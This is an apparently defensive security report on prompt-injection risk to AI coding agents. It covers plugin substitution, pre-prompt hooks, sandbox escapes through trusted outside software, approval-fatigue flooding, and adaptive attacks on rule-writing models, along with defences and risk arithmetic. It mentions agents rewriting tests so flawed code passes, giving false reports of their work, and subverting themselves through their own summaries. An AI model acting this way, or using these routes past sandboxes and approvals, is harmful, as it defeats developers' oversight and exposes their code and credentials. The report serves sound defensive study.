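A team could easily have missed all this. GitHub's documentation wrongly described pinned plugins as immune to later changes in the repository. Digital Matters found no CVE identifier or vendor advisory, so a scanner that matches software against the CVE catalogue would probably have missed the flaw. The release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 list nine changes but not this one. Comparing the installed files with the reviewed snapshot would have revealed a substitution only on a machine where one had already happened. To find the flaw in advance, a tester would have had to try substituting the code.

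AIR sells protection for agent add-ons, and the millions of vulnerable agents it refers to are exposed to attack but not necessarily compromised. An attacker also needs control of the repository behind a plugin that the victim uses. This is plausible, since an owner can turn malicious, have their account stolen or hand the repository to someone else.

### Code that runs before the first prompt

OpenAI's handling of hooks in Codex is a good example of a new permission prompt. A hook is a command that the harness runs automatically at a set point in a session, such as the start, and a malicious repository can include one. *Before the first prompt* (Datadog Security Labs, 2026) describes how OpenAI tightened the rules over several versions. Codex first required the user to trust a project before it would load the project's hooks. It then began to skip each hook until the user had reviewed its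 exact definition, and later added a full review screen at startup.

If someone changes a hook's definition, the user has to review it again. But the approval doesn't cover the contents of any script the definition refers to, so a user who approves a hook may not have approved the code it runs.

Datadog Security Labs then looked for ways to get the same result without a hook, and found one in Codex and another in Claude Code, both using other project settings. In each case, code from the repository ran once the user trusted the folder, before they typed a prompt. Neither method needed the model to respond or the user to approve a command.

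Training and injection probes could not have helped, because they act on what the model reads or does, and the model had not yet done anything. This isn't strictly prompt injection, since nobody gives the model an instruction, but a team still has to count it as a risk because the same malicious repository can cause the same damage. An agent could resist every planted instruction in a test and still run an attacker's code each time someone opened the project.

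Criminals already use similar methods. Datadog Security Labs cites a campaign, described by Microsoft, in which fake recruiters persuaded job applicants to download and trust malicious projects. Once a project was trusted, Visual Studio Code ran a task from it. In another case, three malicious packages installed hooks in Claude Code that ran whenever the developer reopened the project.

Datadog Security Labs provides a search for settings that can start programs, but warns that an empty result doesn't prove a project safe. Its main advice is to treat trusting a project as the same as running its code, and to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable environment without valuable credentials. Datadog is developing a product that detects such attacks, but the advice can be followed without it.

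### When one safeguard weakens another

A patch can work as intended and still weaken another defence. The clearest measurements of this come from Anthropic's September 2026 system card. A classifier reroutes some cybersecurity requests from Claude Fable 5.1 to the older Claude Opus 4.8. It is meant to prevent misuse by users, not to stop prompt injection.

In the coding test with the stronger version of the automated attacker Shade, about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests went to Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered the other 2,826 itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. Since 56.87% of all attempts succeeded, if each attempt involved one request, attacks must have succeeded on almost nine in ten of the requests sent to Opus 4.8.

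The result was even more lopsided with the earlier version of Shade. Among requests that received a valid response, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of those sent to Fable 5.1, and attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the ones it answered. Fable 5.1 answered only 369 itself, again with no successful attacks, so its score mostly measured Opus 4.8. The share handed over was 57% for Opus 5 and zero for Sonnet 5. Anthropic attributes almost all of Fable 5.1's worse result compared with these two models to the handovers.

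By the rule of three, no successes in 2,826 independent trials would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.1%. But the classifier determined which requests Fable 5.1 answered, and it may have kept the most dangerous ones from reaching the model. An injection that tells a coding agent to steal a password can look like a request for help with hacking. Fable 5.1 might have resisted those attacks too, but this test can't show whether it would have.

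Running the same attacks on Claude Mythos 5.1 would help settle the matter, because it is the same model with looser cybersecurity restrictions. But Anthropic now requires outside testers to keep its blocking classifiers on, so they would presumably need an exception.

In the browser test, attackers succeeded in 29 of 1,100 attempts when the additional safeguards were off. Older models took over in about 16% of attempts and accounted for 21 of the successes, roughly 12% of the attempts they handled. The other eight attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 itself, just under 1% of the attempts it handled. With automatic mode and its injection probes on, no attack succeeded.

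A static test would have missed the problem. On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded in 1 of 1,653 runs that passed to the older model and 4 of 5,471 runs that did not, which are nearly equal rates. The weakness appeared only when the attacker was strong enough to exploit the older model. A team that adds a filter for any purpose should therefore repeat its adaptive tests with the filter on and record which model answered each request.

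### Four checks after a patch

The tester should first replay the original attack on both the old and new versions. If it fails on both, the result doesn't show whether the patch works, because the test setup may have changed or the agent may never have read the planted text. The tester should also record the settings in force during each run. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan had mislabelled some earlier results because a new default turned on the models' "thinking" in runs that were supposed to have it off. Even a perfect replay tests only one combination of route, wording and action.

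The next step is to test published variants of the attack. RyotaK's eight methods share a single CVE identifier, so a team that replayed one and marked the CVE as closed would have left seven untested. For a wording filter, the variants should include rewordings by someone who didn't write the filter. This check misses variants that nobody has published, and a vendor may have patched only those that were published. A design change, such as Anthropic's move to an allowlist, is a better sign because it can stop variants the vendor never saw.

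To test adjacent routes, a tester keeps the harmful action and changes how the attacker's material arrives. After the hook review in Codex, a tester would ask what else in a project can start a program, as Datadog Security Labs did. One place to look is Git, which most projects use to track changes to their code. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) reported eight flaws in September, four of them still unpatched, that let a repository's Git settings run commands through seven coding agents. A team that uses several agents should also try the attack on each one, since Plugin4Shell affected four products that had the same omission. Testers will miss any route that isn't in the inventory.

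Finally, the team should test the whole product as its developers use it, with the same extensions, permission settings and filters. Testing the parts separately can miss features that bring in outside material. *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (Zorz, 2026) reported in October on vulnerabilities in the browsers inside several coding tools. In VS Code and Codex, a single file could expose everything on a developer's disk, and neither tool had a patch. Permission settings and sandboxing also interact in ways that make it harder to understand what an agent may do, according to NCC Group, a security consultancy that examined Claude Code, Cursor and Codex.

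Testing the whole product is slow, and a failure may not show which part caused it. The result also applies only to the configuration tested, and a new model, plugin or default setting can make it out of date within days. A team therefore needs a set of these tests that is small enough to repeat.

### Why teams should still patch promptly

The team can install a patch before completing these checks and record the problem as partly closed in the meantime. Even an incomplete patch blocks the attack that is easiest to copy, and the attacks it leaves open were already possible before the team installed it.

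Waiting for a public warning is risky because attackers may know about a flaw first. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes a vulnerability in the version of Claude Code that runs automatically on GitHub. It could have let an attacker compromise any repository that used the workflow, including Anthropic's own. Attackers were exploiting variants of the related configuration mistakes before the article appeared.

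Plugin4Shell shows how much installing updates promptly can help. Anthropic released the repaired version of Claude Code on 16 June, 93 days before AIR published the flaw. Users who updated automatically had protection for those three months without knowing they needed it. A team that postponed the update because the release notes seemed to list only minor fixes would have stayed exposed.

Updates can also break a team's work or change a default. In mid-2025, Cursor asked by default before running any terminal command, but by June 2026 its default was Auto-review, which relies partly on a classifier. A team should compare its permission settings before and after each update. If the new version causes serious trouble, the team should consider turning off the feature that the known attack used before going back to the old version. Going back makes that attack possible again.

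Sometimes there is no patch to install. Digital Matters recommends that Copilot users exposed to Plugin4Shell control who can add plugin sources and find out which repositories their pinned plugins come from. A team that can't vouch for a repository's owner can remove the plugin until GitHub releases a fix.

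## Limiting the damage when an injection succeeds

When a patch covers only the known case, or no patch exists, a team can still restrict what the agent can do. A structural limit is a restriction that holds whether or not anyone recognises an attack. For example, an agent on a machine with no network connection cannot send a password to a stranger, even if someone plants an instruction of a kind nobody has seen before.

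An attacker looks for the text x with the highest chance of success, and a developer can test only a few of the possible texts. A structural limit makes much of that search pointless. Let A be the set of actions that the harness and the operating system will carry out for the agent. For every action a outside A,

Pr(the agent carries out a | x) = 0, whatever x is.

Restricting a coding agent to a set of permitted actions limits the damage even from an unknown injection, because the software that enforces the restriction checks the action and ignores the text that led to it. An injection can still cause the agent to take any permitted action. The developer therefore has to choose the permitted actions well and make sure that no other program will carry out forbidden ones on the agent's behalf.

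Developers can test such a limit without writing any prompt injections. *Bounded Agents* (2026) assumed that an attacker fully controlled the model. The test inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, after the first legitimate call, and checked whether the enforcement software blocked it. A better-worded injection could not have changed the result, but a different tool call might have.

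### Permissions and credentials

Least privilege means giving the agent only the access its task requires. In the Azure DevOps demonstration, the agent used the developer's permissions to read a second project's wiki. If the agent had held a credential for only the first project, the service would have refused the request. This protection works only if the service enforces its permissions and the agent finds no stronger credential elsewhere on the machine.

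A short-lived credential limits how long a thief can use it, but it doesn't stop an injection from making the agent misuse the credential during the session the team issued it for. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) makes the related point that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing what the agent is authorized to do there.

Credentials are safer still if the agent never has access to them. NVIDIA recommends this in its sandboxing guidance, and *AI Agent Security in 2026* (slavadubrov, 2026) mentions a commercial service that keeps credentials in a vault outside the agent's sandbox. A separate program can then add the credential to requests that the team permits. An injection can't reveal a password the agent doesn't have, but it can still make the agent send a permitted request.

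Strict permissions can also block legitimate work. *aiAuthZ* (2026) tested an allowlist on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two current models. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% on both, because the allowlist blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The test was very small, with 20 attacked cases per condition, and no attack succeeded even without the allowlist. Comparable measurements seem to be missing for short-lived credentials, which probably disrupt long tasks most because they can expire before the task is finished.

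### Sandboxes and what happens outside them

In a sandbox, the operating system restricts which files a program can use and which connections it can open. These restrictions also apply to programs that the agent starts. In the 0DIN demonstration, Claude Code ran a setup script that fetched a harmful command the model never read. A sandbox without network access would have stopped the script from fetching it.

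Many teams need to allow some connections, for example to a package registry or the company's code host. Data can still leak through an allowed site if outsiders can read what the agent posts there. The Azure DevOps agent leaked the wiki pages by posting them in a pull request on the same service it needed for its work.

The guarantee also covers only what happens inside the sandbox. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, July 2026) reported seven ways past the restrictions in Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. In almost every case the agent wrote something it had permission to write, and trusted software outside the sandbox later ran it or acted on it.

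Four of the seven findings involved files in the project folder, such as settings that an editor or one of its extensions uses to start programs. Another affected Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI, where the agent could use Docker, a background service with wide privileges on the developer's machine, to do things the sandbox blocked the agent from doing itself. Codex also treated commands as safe if their names were on a list, without checking their options. Antigravity's macOS sandbox allowed every operation that wasn't on a denylist, the same weakness that led Cursor to drop its own denylist.

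Cursor and OpenAI fixed the flaws in their products, and the Docker problem also has a fix. Google accepted both Antigravity findings as valid but lowered their severity because a developer would first have to trust a malicious repository. It did not patch them, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*. Developers download and trust unfamiliar repositories all the time, so this condition provides limited protection. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel work for Pillar Security, which sells monitoring for such machines, but the vendors' fixes are good evidence that the flaws were real.

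A team that relies on a sandbox therefore has to consider what other software will do with the agent's files. Cohen and colleagues recommend requiring approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can start a program, and blocking the agent's access to privileged local services it doesn't need. A team can go further by giving the agent a separate copy of the project and inspecting the changes before any editor on the developer's machine opens them.

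Sandboxes save users some work. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for permission 84% less often when it could act freely inside one, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). Configuring the sandbox offsets part of this benefit. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Figures on how often sandboxes stop agents from completing tasks are hard to find.

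### Approval by a person

The harness can limit the damage from a successful injection by blocking every risky action until the user approves it. This works only if the approval request shows what the action will do and the user reads it.

Both conditions often fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files, and found that the user's review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically, often to avoid answering hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative. A request to run a setup script, for example, looks routine and doesn't show the commands in the script. (Some reports fall into both groups.)

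Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. This doesn't necessarily mean they are careless, since most requests are probably for safe commands. Hyrax reports a more informative test, in which human testers stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

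Smaller studies suggest why. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three of 16 participants said they read requests carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to stop them. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping review when short of time. An attacker can also cause fatigue deliberately by flooding the user with requests. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), this attack always succeeded against one kind of simulated user when the harness didn't limit the number of requests, and succeeded 45–60% of the time when it did.

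*Approve What, Exactly?* also provides the best available estimate of how much approval requests interfere with ordinary work. With simulated users and accurate descriptions of each action, the agent completed all 97 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and asked for approval 0.75 times per task on average. Real users might do worse, because they get tired and sometimes refuse legitimate actions. Still, a person is much more likely to read a request when there is one per task than when there are hundreds. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, which suggests that they read some things carefully.

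Anthropic's alternative is the classifier in automatic mode, which blocked 89% of the dangerous commands (937 of 1,053), a far higher share than the testers did. Its performance also didn't decline during a session. But it depends on correctly identifying dangerous commands, so it isn't a structural limit, and an adaptive attacker may find commands that it allows.

### Rules for tool calls

Progent (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool call against a list of rules before the harness carries it out. Each rule names a tool and the arguments it may receive. For example, a rule can allow the agent to send chat messages only to Alice. Ordinary software does the checking and blocks any call that no rule allows.

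Writing rules by hand for every task would take too long, so a language model writes them from the user's request and updates them as the agent learns more. Planted text could fool this model too. Progent therefore compares each proposed set of rules with the current one. If A(P) is the set of calls that rules P allow, the new rules P′ take effect automatically only when

A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

which means that they allow nothing the old ones didn't. Any expansion needs approval. Between approvals, the agent's permissions can only stay the same or shrink.

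Shi and colleagues illustrate this with a user who asks an agent to carry out a to-do list in an email. The initial rules allow the agent only to find that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent messages and post the summary to a chat service, so the agent needs permission to read the messages and post the summary. This expands the rules, and the user approves it. The agent then finds the user's name on the chat service, and Progent automatically restricts posting to that recipient. One of the recent messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Even if the rule-writing model proposes letting the agent send email, Progent identifies this as an expansion and the user can refuse it.

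The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest and clear, that the initial rules fit it, and that whoever approves expansions refuses the bad ones. It also covers only calls that pass through Progent. One version works without changes to the agent but can't control its built-in tools, which in coding agents often include tools for editing files and running commands. Rules for a command tool also depend on predicting what a command will do from its text, which caused problems for the allowlists in Claude Code and Cursor.

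On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. In that test, Shi and colleagues had Progent automatically approve every expansion of the agent's permissions, to imitate a careless user. The guarantee against unapproved expansion therefore played no part, and the 1.0% reflects how well the model wrote the rules. When a security-conscious person reviewed the initial rules and each expansion, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of updates needed that person's approval.

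Progent reduced task completion much more on tasks that the agent couldn't plan in advance. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, point out that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. They built 60 tasks that all require this, a third of them on GitHub, and included helpful instructions in the material the agent reads. Three commercial models completed 52–60% of these tasks without a defence and 7–25% with Progent. The model that wrote Progent's rules had trouble choosing permissions for a larger set of tools, and its mistakes accumulated until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. Li and colleagues had told the agents not to ask the user for confirmation, so the agents might have completed more tasks if a user had been there to answer questions.

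### The June 2026 test of Progent

Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke in 2025 tried to recognise attacks or train the model to resist them. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, asked whether defences outside the model would do better against an adaptive attacker. They tested Progent with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on eight tasks from each of three AgentDojo settings, and repeated the study three times.

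An ordinary attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. The researchers then wrote an attack that presented the harmful action as routine and already authorised, to get the model that writes Progent's rules to permit it. This attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. Progent also reduced the share of tasks completed under the ordinary attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

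The adaptive attack may have been weak. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that the wording they chose to fool the rule-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey the injection. They didn't check this by trying the same attack on an agent without Progent. One of the three settings also contributed little, because no attack succeeded there even without a defence. Ma and colleagues' automated attacker had a somewhat higher success rate against Progent, 7.7%, on a different model.

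Narisetty and colleagues work for a company that builds this kind of defence, and they present the result as preliminary. They hadn't yet tried an attack that uses only actions the rules already allow. *NOMOS* (2026), which tested a different system of rules on AgentDojo, found that such attacks can succeed. In the banking tasks, where 44–47% of attacks had succeeded without the rules, no attack that the benchmark counts led to a forbidden call. But some injections diverted payments to payees the user already had, which the rules permitted and the benchmark didn't count as a success. In the office tasks, the agent also deleted things on an attacker's orders in nine cases.

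### Separating the plan from the data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, keeps outside text away from the model that decides what to do. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how it works. A planning model receives the user's request and writes a short program of the steps to take. A separate reading model extracts facts from emails, files or web pages, but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, calls the tools, and stores the extracted facts without showing them to the planning model.

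Suppose a user asks the agent to send some meeting notes to the address in a document. The planner writes three steps: get the notes, extract the address, and send the notes there. Planted text in the document can't add a step that deletes files, because the planner never reads the document, but it can make the reading model return the attacker's address. The interpreter therefore labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks the labels before it calls a tool. A rule could block sending private notes to an address that came from an untrusted document.

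CaMeL guarantees that outside text can't add steps to the plan, but the text can still determine which planned steps the program takes, as *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) explains. If the plan says to install an update when a web page reports one, whoever controls the page can trigger the installation. The guarantee also depends on correct labels and rules, and on the user not pasting a stranger's text into the request. Debenedetti and colleagues themselves showed that private information could leak indirectly, for example through whether the program stopped with an error.

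Narisetty and colleagues report that, in CaMeL's original evaluation, agents completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with CaMeL and 84% without a defence, and that CaMeL used nearly three times as many tokens. Agents using CaMeL completed none of Li and colleagues' 60 tasks, whichever model they used, so it means little that no attacks succeeded either.

Debugging is much like those 60 tasks, because an agent asked to find out why a test fails can't make a complete plan before it reads the error message. CaMeL would suit a more predictable job, such as updating a version number in a fixed set of files. *Trident* (November 2026) tries to allow more flexibility. Its planner proposes one tool call at a time and can ask a separate model questions about outside text, but each answer has to fit a predefined format. A third model, which sees only trusted information, writes the rules. The planner can then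 respond to what it finds without reading the outside text itself, although a false answer in the right format could still mislead it.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) helps developers decide which abilities to combine. It lists three properties:

- The agent processes untrustworthy inputs.
- The agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- The agent can change things or communicate with the outside world.

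The most serious attacks need an agent that can read planted text, reach something valuable, and then act on it or send it out. An agent should therefore have at most two of these three abilities in one session. If it needs all three, a person or another reliable check should supervise it.

An ordinary coding agent on a developer's laptop has all three properties. The agent in Meta's coding example can access and change production systems, so Meta restricts its inputs. Software filters everything the agent reads by author, and people review material that the filter wrongly excludes. Such an agent could work on a company's internal code, but it would not see the public issues, package documentation and customer error reports that many bug fixes depend on.

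The rule depends on a missing property being really absent, which is difficult to ensure for inputs because text gets copied. For example, a filter that checks a file's recorded author would miss a stranger's text that a colleague's agent had copied into the file. Meta warns that designs that follow the rule can still fail, for instance when a user confirms a warning without reading it. Meta gives no measurements of how many tasks agents can no longer do under the rule, and the number would depend on which property the team gives up.

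### The filter that leaked nothing

Another option is to let the agent communicate but check what it sends. Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, compared nine configurations, including one with no defence, against an automated attacker that learned from each round. Only the two with an output filter leaked nothing. The filter was ordinary software that blocked any reply containing parts of the system prompt, which held three secrets. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks. (They describe six runs of 5,000 attacks each, which would make 30,000. The lower figure fits the three runs that used the filter alone.)

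The task was very narrow. The attacker typed directly into a chat with one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and tried to extract three fixed strings that the filter already knew. The agent had no tools and read no outside documents, so the study didn't test indirect injection.

The scoring also made a perfect result almost inevitable, because the filter looked for the same kind of exact match that the researchers used to count leaks. They counted a leak when a reply contained a secret, the chatbot's name, or seven or more consecutive words of the system prompt. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that a reply disclosing a secret in encoded or reworded form could have passed the filter without counting as a leak. The result does show that persuasion never turned the filter off. The defences that relied on the model to follow instructions all began to leak within 25 rounds, although two of them prevented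 the most serious leaks for more than 200 rounds.

A coding agent can send information in many ways besides its reply, such as web requests, commits and comments, and it can run programs that change how the information looks. A filter on the final message would miss all of this. Exact matching is still useful for stopping an agent from committing a known password in plain text.

### An agent that can only edit code

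This time, the team runs the agent from the earlier example, which fixes failing tests in auth.ts, in a sandbox with a copy of the repository and the packages already installed. The sandbox has no network connection, no credentials and no access to services on the developer's machine. When the agent finishes, it leaves its changes for a person to review. The table covers the worst case, in which the agent obeys every planted instruction it reads.

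| Harm | What the limits prevent | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing credentials | The agent has none to steal | Passwords that someone left in the repository |
| Sending out private code | Any transfer during the session | Private text in the proposed changes, if the team later publishes them |
| Downloading malicious software | Any download during the session | Malicious code already in the repository or its packages |
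| Misusing other services | Posting, paying or deploying from the sandbox | Nothing during the session |
| Destroying files | Damage outside the copy | Lost work in the copy |
| Taking over the developer's machine | Direct access from the sandbox | Files that trusted software outside later runs |
| Misleading the user | Nothing | A false report of what the agent did |
| Adding flawed code | Nothing | Flaws that reach users after a merge |

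These limits would have prevented the theft of credentials in the Sentry demonstration and the takeover in 0DIN's, at least during the session. But they also stop the agent from looking up documentation, installing a missing package or fetching an error report, so a developer has to supply whatever it needs. A team could measure how much this hurts the agent's work by giving it a sample of old bugs with and without the limits and comparing how many it fixes.

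Flawed code is the most serious remaining harm. The user asked the agent to edit auth.ts, so every limit has to permit the edit. If planted text leads the agent to weaken a login check while it repairs the test, the agent is still using a permitted tool on a permitted file. Blocking that edit with a rule for tool calls would require checking whether the new code is secure, which is far harder than checking a file name. NVIDIA states that its sandbox guidance doesn't cover manipulated output, and leaves that responsibility to the user.

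Once someone merges the change, the code may run on a server that has network access, customer data and the company's credentials. The sandbox's restrictions don't apply there. The attacker has to wait, and the flaw has to get past the tests and the reviewer, but the damage could be greater than anything the agent could have done on a laptop.

Reviewers may become less careful as they get used to agents. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews; each had reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become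 more lenient in general.

The agents may have been writing better code by then, which would justify more approvals and fewer comments. Yu and colleagues didn't measure code quality over time, so they can't rule this out. They also didn't test whether reviewers notice malicious changes. Still, their suggestions are easy to adopt. A team can rotate reviewers so nobody handles most of the agents' work, and have a second person check some of the changes when one reviewer has approved a long run of them.

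A team can also make the review easier by restricting which files the agent may change. Fixing auth.ts rarely requires new build settings or editor configuration, and blocking changes to those files would also prevent some of the sandbox escapes that Cohen and colleagues found. Tests need similar care, because an agent that can rewrite them can make flawed code pass. The reviewer should treat the agent's code changes like those from an unknown outside contributor, since a stranger's text may have shaped them.

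## Estimating and recording the risk that remains

A team that has tested, patched and restricted its coding agent still has to decide whether the remaining risk is small enough to keep using it. The evidence is incomplete on both how likely an attack is to succeed and how much damage it would do. Writing the judgement down makes the team separate what it measured from what it assumed. It also lets a colleague find weak assumptions later, when the model has changed and the person who made the judgement may have left.

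### What to record

The entries below belong to an invented team whose agent works on one internal product.

| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Tests | Anthropic's published coding results, and the team's own replay of 60 known attacks |
| Attackers | The authors of the known attacks, and an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario |
| Routes in the team's test | Source files, instruction files and pull request descriptions |
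| Listed routes without a test | Error reports, web pages and package code |
| Version and settings | Claude Fable 5.1 with thinking and injection probes on; a filter sends some requests to Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Reach of a successful attack | One repository and a test database, but no production credentials |
| Unknown | How often sessions meet planted text, and which routes the inventory lacks |
| Review | The person responsible, the date, and the events that reopen the judgement |

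The record needs its entry for version and settings because they can greatly change the measured risk. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), Claude Fable 5's attack success rate against an adaptive attacker in coding was 0.41% in Anthropic's June system card and 9.70% in its September card. A record that named only the model could have contained either figure. One difference is that the September test included requests that a filter handed to Opus 4.8, which answered nearly all of them. This is probably not the whole explanation, because Opus 4.8's own rate in June was only 2.09%. The attacker or another setting may also have changed.

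The risk also depends on the type of work. VentureBeat reports that an attack on Claude Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. With safeguards, the chance within 200 attempts was 57.1%.

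Not every developer publishes figures this detailed. In early 2026, OpenAI gave benchmark scores without a breakdown by type of work, and Google described only improvements over its earlier models. A team that uses a model without such figures should record the risk as "unknown" rather than use another company's rate. It could also commission an independent test, as VentureBeat recommends.

### A worked estimate

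Suppose the team runs 2,000 agent sessions a week, and 1 session in 500 meets planted text by a route in the inventory. Both numbers are invented. They give four encounters a week, or 208 a year. If each encounter counts as one attempt, then

expected successes per year = 208 × attack success rate.

Anthropic's September results for Fable 5.1 include three attack success rates: 0.07% for known attacks, 2.05% for an adaptive attacker in coding with probes on, and 12.80% for a stronger version of that attacker. Some successful attacks will do no harm, perhaps because a stolen credential has expired or a reviewer rejects the altered code. The last two columns are based on the assumption that 10% of successful attacks cause harm.

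| Success rate | Successes per year | Harmful successes per year | Average time between harmful successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 69 years |
| 2.05% | 4.3 | 0.43 | 2.3 years |
| 12.80% | 27 | 2.7 | 4.5 months |

The figure in the bottom row is more than 180 times the one in the top row, although the team, the agent and the number of encounters are the same. The choice of attacker therefore affects the estimate far more than refining the arithmetic would.

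The top row is closer to the risk from people who copy published attacks, and the bottom row to the risk from a determined specialist. A team whose code runs in thousands of banks should give more weight to the specialist. None of the rows is a forecast. The 0.07% comes from tests that ran without probes and included work other than coding, so the rows differ in more than the attacker's skill. The adaptive attackers had also practised on the test scenarios.

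The exposure figure could also be badly wrong. The web scan that Damianakis and Psounis cite found injections at roughly one address in 100,000. If each session read 20 pages drawn at random from that scan, about 1 session in 5,000 would encounter an injection, a tenth of the assumed share. But the pages that agents read and the places where attackers plant text are not random.

The team has the most control over the share of successful injections that cause harm. Removing a credential from the agent's machine can lower that share even if injections succeed just as often.

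An annual average also doesn't show whether successes cluster. At 0.15 successes a year, the chance of at least one in any year is about 14% if the encounters are independent. If every encounter involves a copy of the same text, the attacks may all succeed or all fail. The record should therefore include a bad case next to the average, such as a text that works in all of the roughly 17 sessions that encounter planted text in a month.

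### A separate term for unlisted routes

The estimate so far covers only the routes in the team's inventory. Unlisted routes need their own term:

U = 104,000 × e × p,

where 104,000 is the number of sessions in a year, e is the share that meet planted text by an unlisted route, and p is the chance that the agent then obeys it. No test supplies e or p. Testers can't plant text in a place they haven't thought of, and once they think of it, the route belongs in the inventory.

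An automated attacker that OpenAI trained against its browser agent found strategies that had appeared in neither the company's human testing nor outside reports. This is good evidence that people miss some attacks, though it doesn't give a value for U. The strategies were new ways of steering an agent, which is slightly different from new routes.

Willison's posts tagged “prompt-injection” include a case where OpenAI caught some models in training subverting themselves through the summaries that agents write when they run short of context. An inventory that lists only text from outsiders would leave out these summaries.

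No single value for U is defensible, so the team can show the results under an optimistic and a pessimistic assumption. Both assume that 1 session in 5,000 encounters planted text by an unlisted route, which gives about 21 encounters a year. The optimistic assumption is that the agent resists this text as well as it resists text on listed routes. The pessimistic assumption is that the agent obeys it 85% of the time, the rate that press coverage gave for Tenet Security's attack using planted error reports. That attack used a route missing from the main survey of attacks on coding agents, but 85% is still a harsh assumption because it comes from a security company's demonstration of an attack that worked well.

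| Success rate on listed routes | Listed routes, successes per year | Unlisted routes, optimistic | Unlisted routes, pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07% | 0.15 | 0.015 | 18 |
| 2.05% | 4.3 | 0.43 | 18 |
| 12.80% | 27 | 2.7 | 18 |

Adding the terms would give a total between 0.16 and 44 successes a year, depending on the row and the assumption. A single figure from that range would look like a measurement, but it would depend mostly on guesses.

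It could also lead to a bad decision. With the middle row and the pessimistic assumption, the total is about 22. A new defence that halved the success rate on listed routes and had no effect elsewhere would reduce the total by only 10%, so the team might decide not to buy it. With the optimistic assumption, the same defence would reduce the total by 45%, although only the invented number has changed.

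Keeping the terms apart also helps the team decide what to do next. Tests and patches mostly reduce the risk on listed routes, so for unlisted routes the team has to rely more on structural limits and on noticing an attack soon after it begins.

### How long a new route can go unnoticed

Monitoring can replace some of the assumptions with counts. If a team can log what its injection probes flag and check for false alarms, it can estimate the minimum rate at which injections appear in its sessions. The true rate also includes the injections the probes miss.

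A year without a detected attack is weaker evidence than it seems. An agent that obeys a planted instruction may still finish the user's task, leaving little for anyone to notice. Suppose the team notices one successful attack in 20. Even at 27 successes a year, it would have about a 26% chance of noticing none. If successes occur independently at a rate of r per year and the team notices a share d of them, the average wait for the first detection is

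1 / (r × d) years.

If the team notices one in 20 successful attacks (d = 1/20), the average time until it notices one is nine months at 27 successes a year and 4.7 years at 4.3 successes a year. For the unlisted routes in the pessimistic case, with 18 successes a year, the average is a little over 13 months. On average, 19 attacks would succeed unnoticed before the team noticed one.

The agent's supplier can see more, because it may recognise a pattern in attempts across many customers. OpenAI looks for attacks across its services, has its automated attacker imitate the techniques it finds, and uses the results to improve its defences. Customers benefit even if OpenAI never publishes the attack, but a customer needs to know which route the attacker used to correct its own inventory.

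Disclosure programmes tell vendors about attacks that outside researchers find, often before criminals use them. The vendor usually gets some time to respond before publication, and users may be exposed during that time without knowing it. Sentry had six days between learning of the planted error reports and Tenet Security's article, and the vendors affected by Plugin4Shell had about three months. Neither period includes the time before the researchers found the problem. Nobody can measure that time reliably, because an earlier attacker would have had no reason to report the problem.

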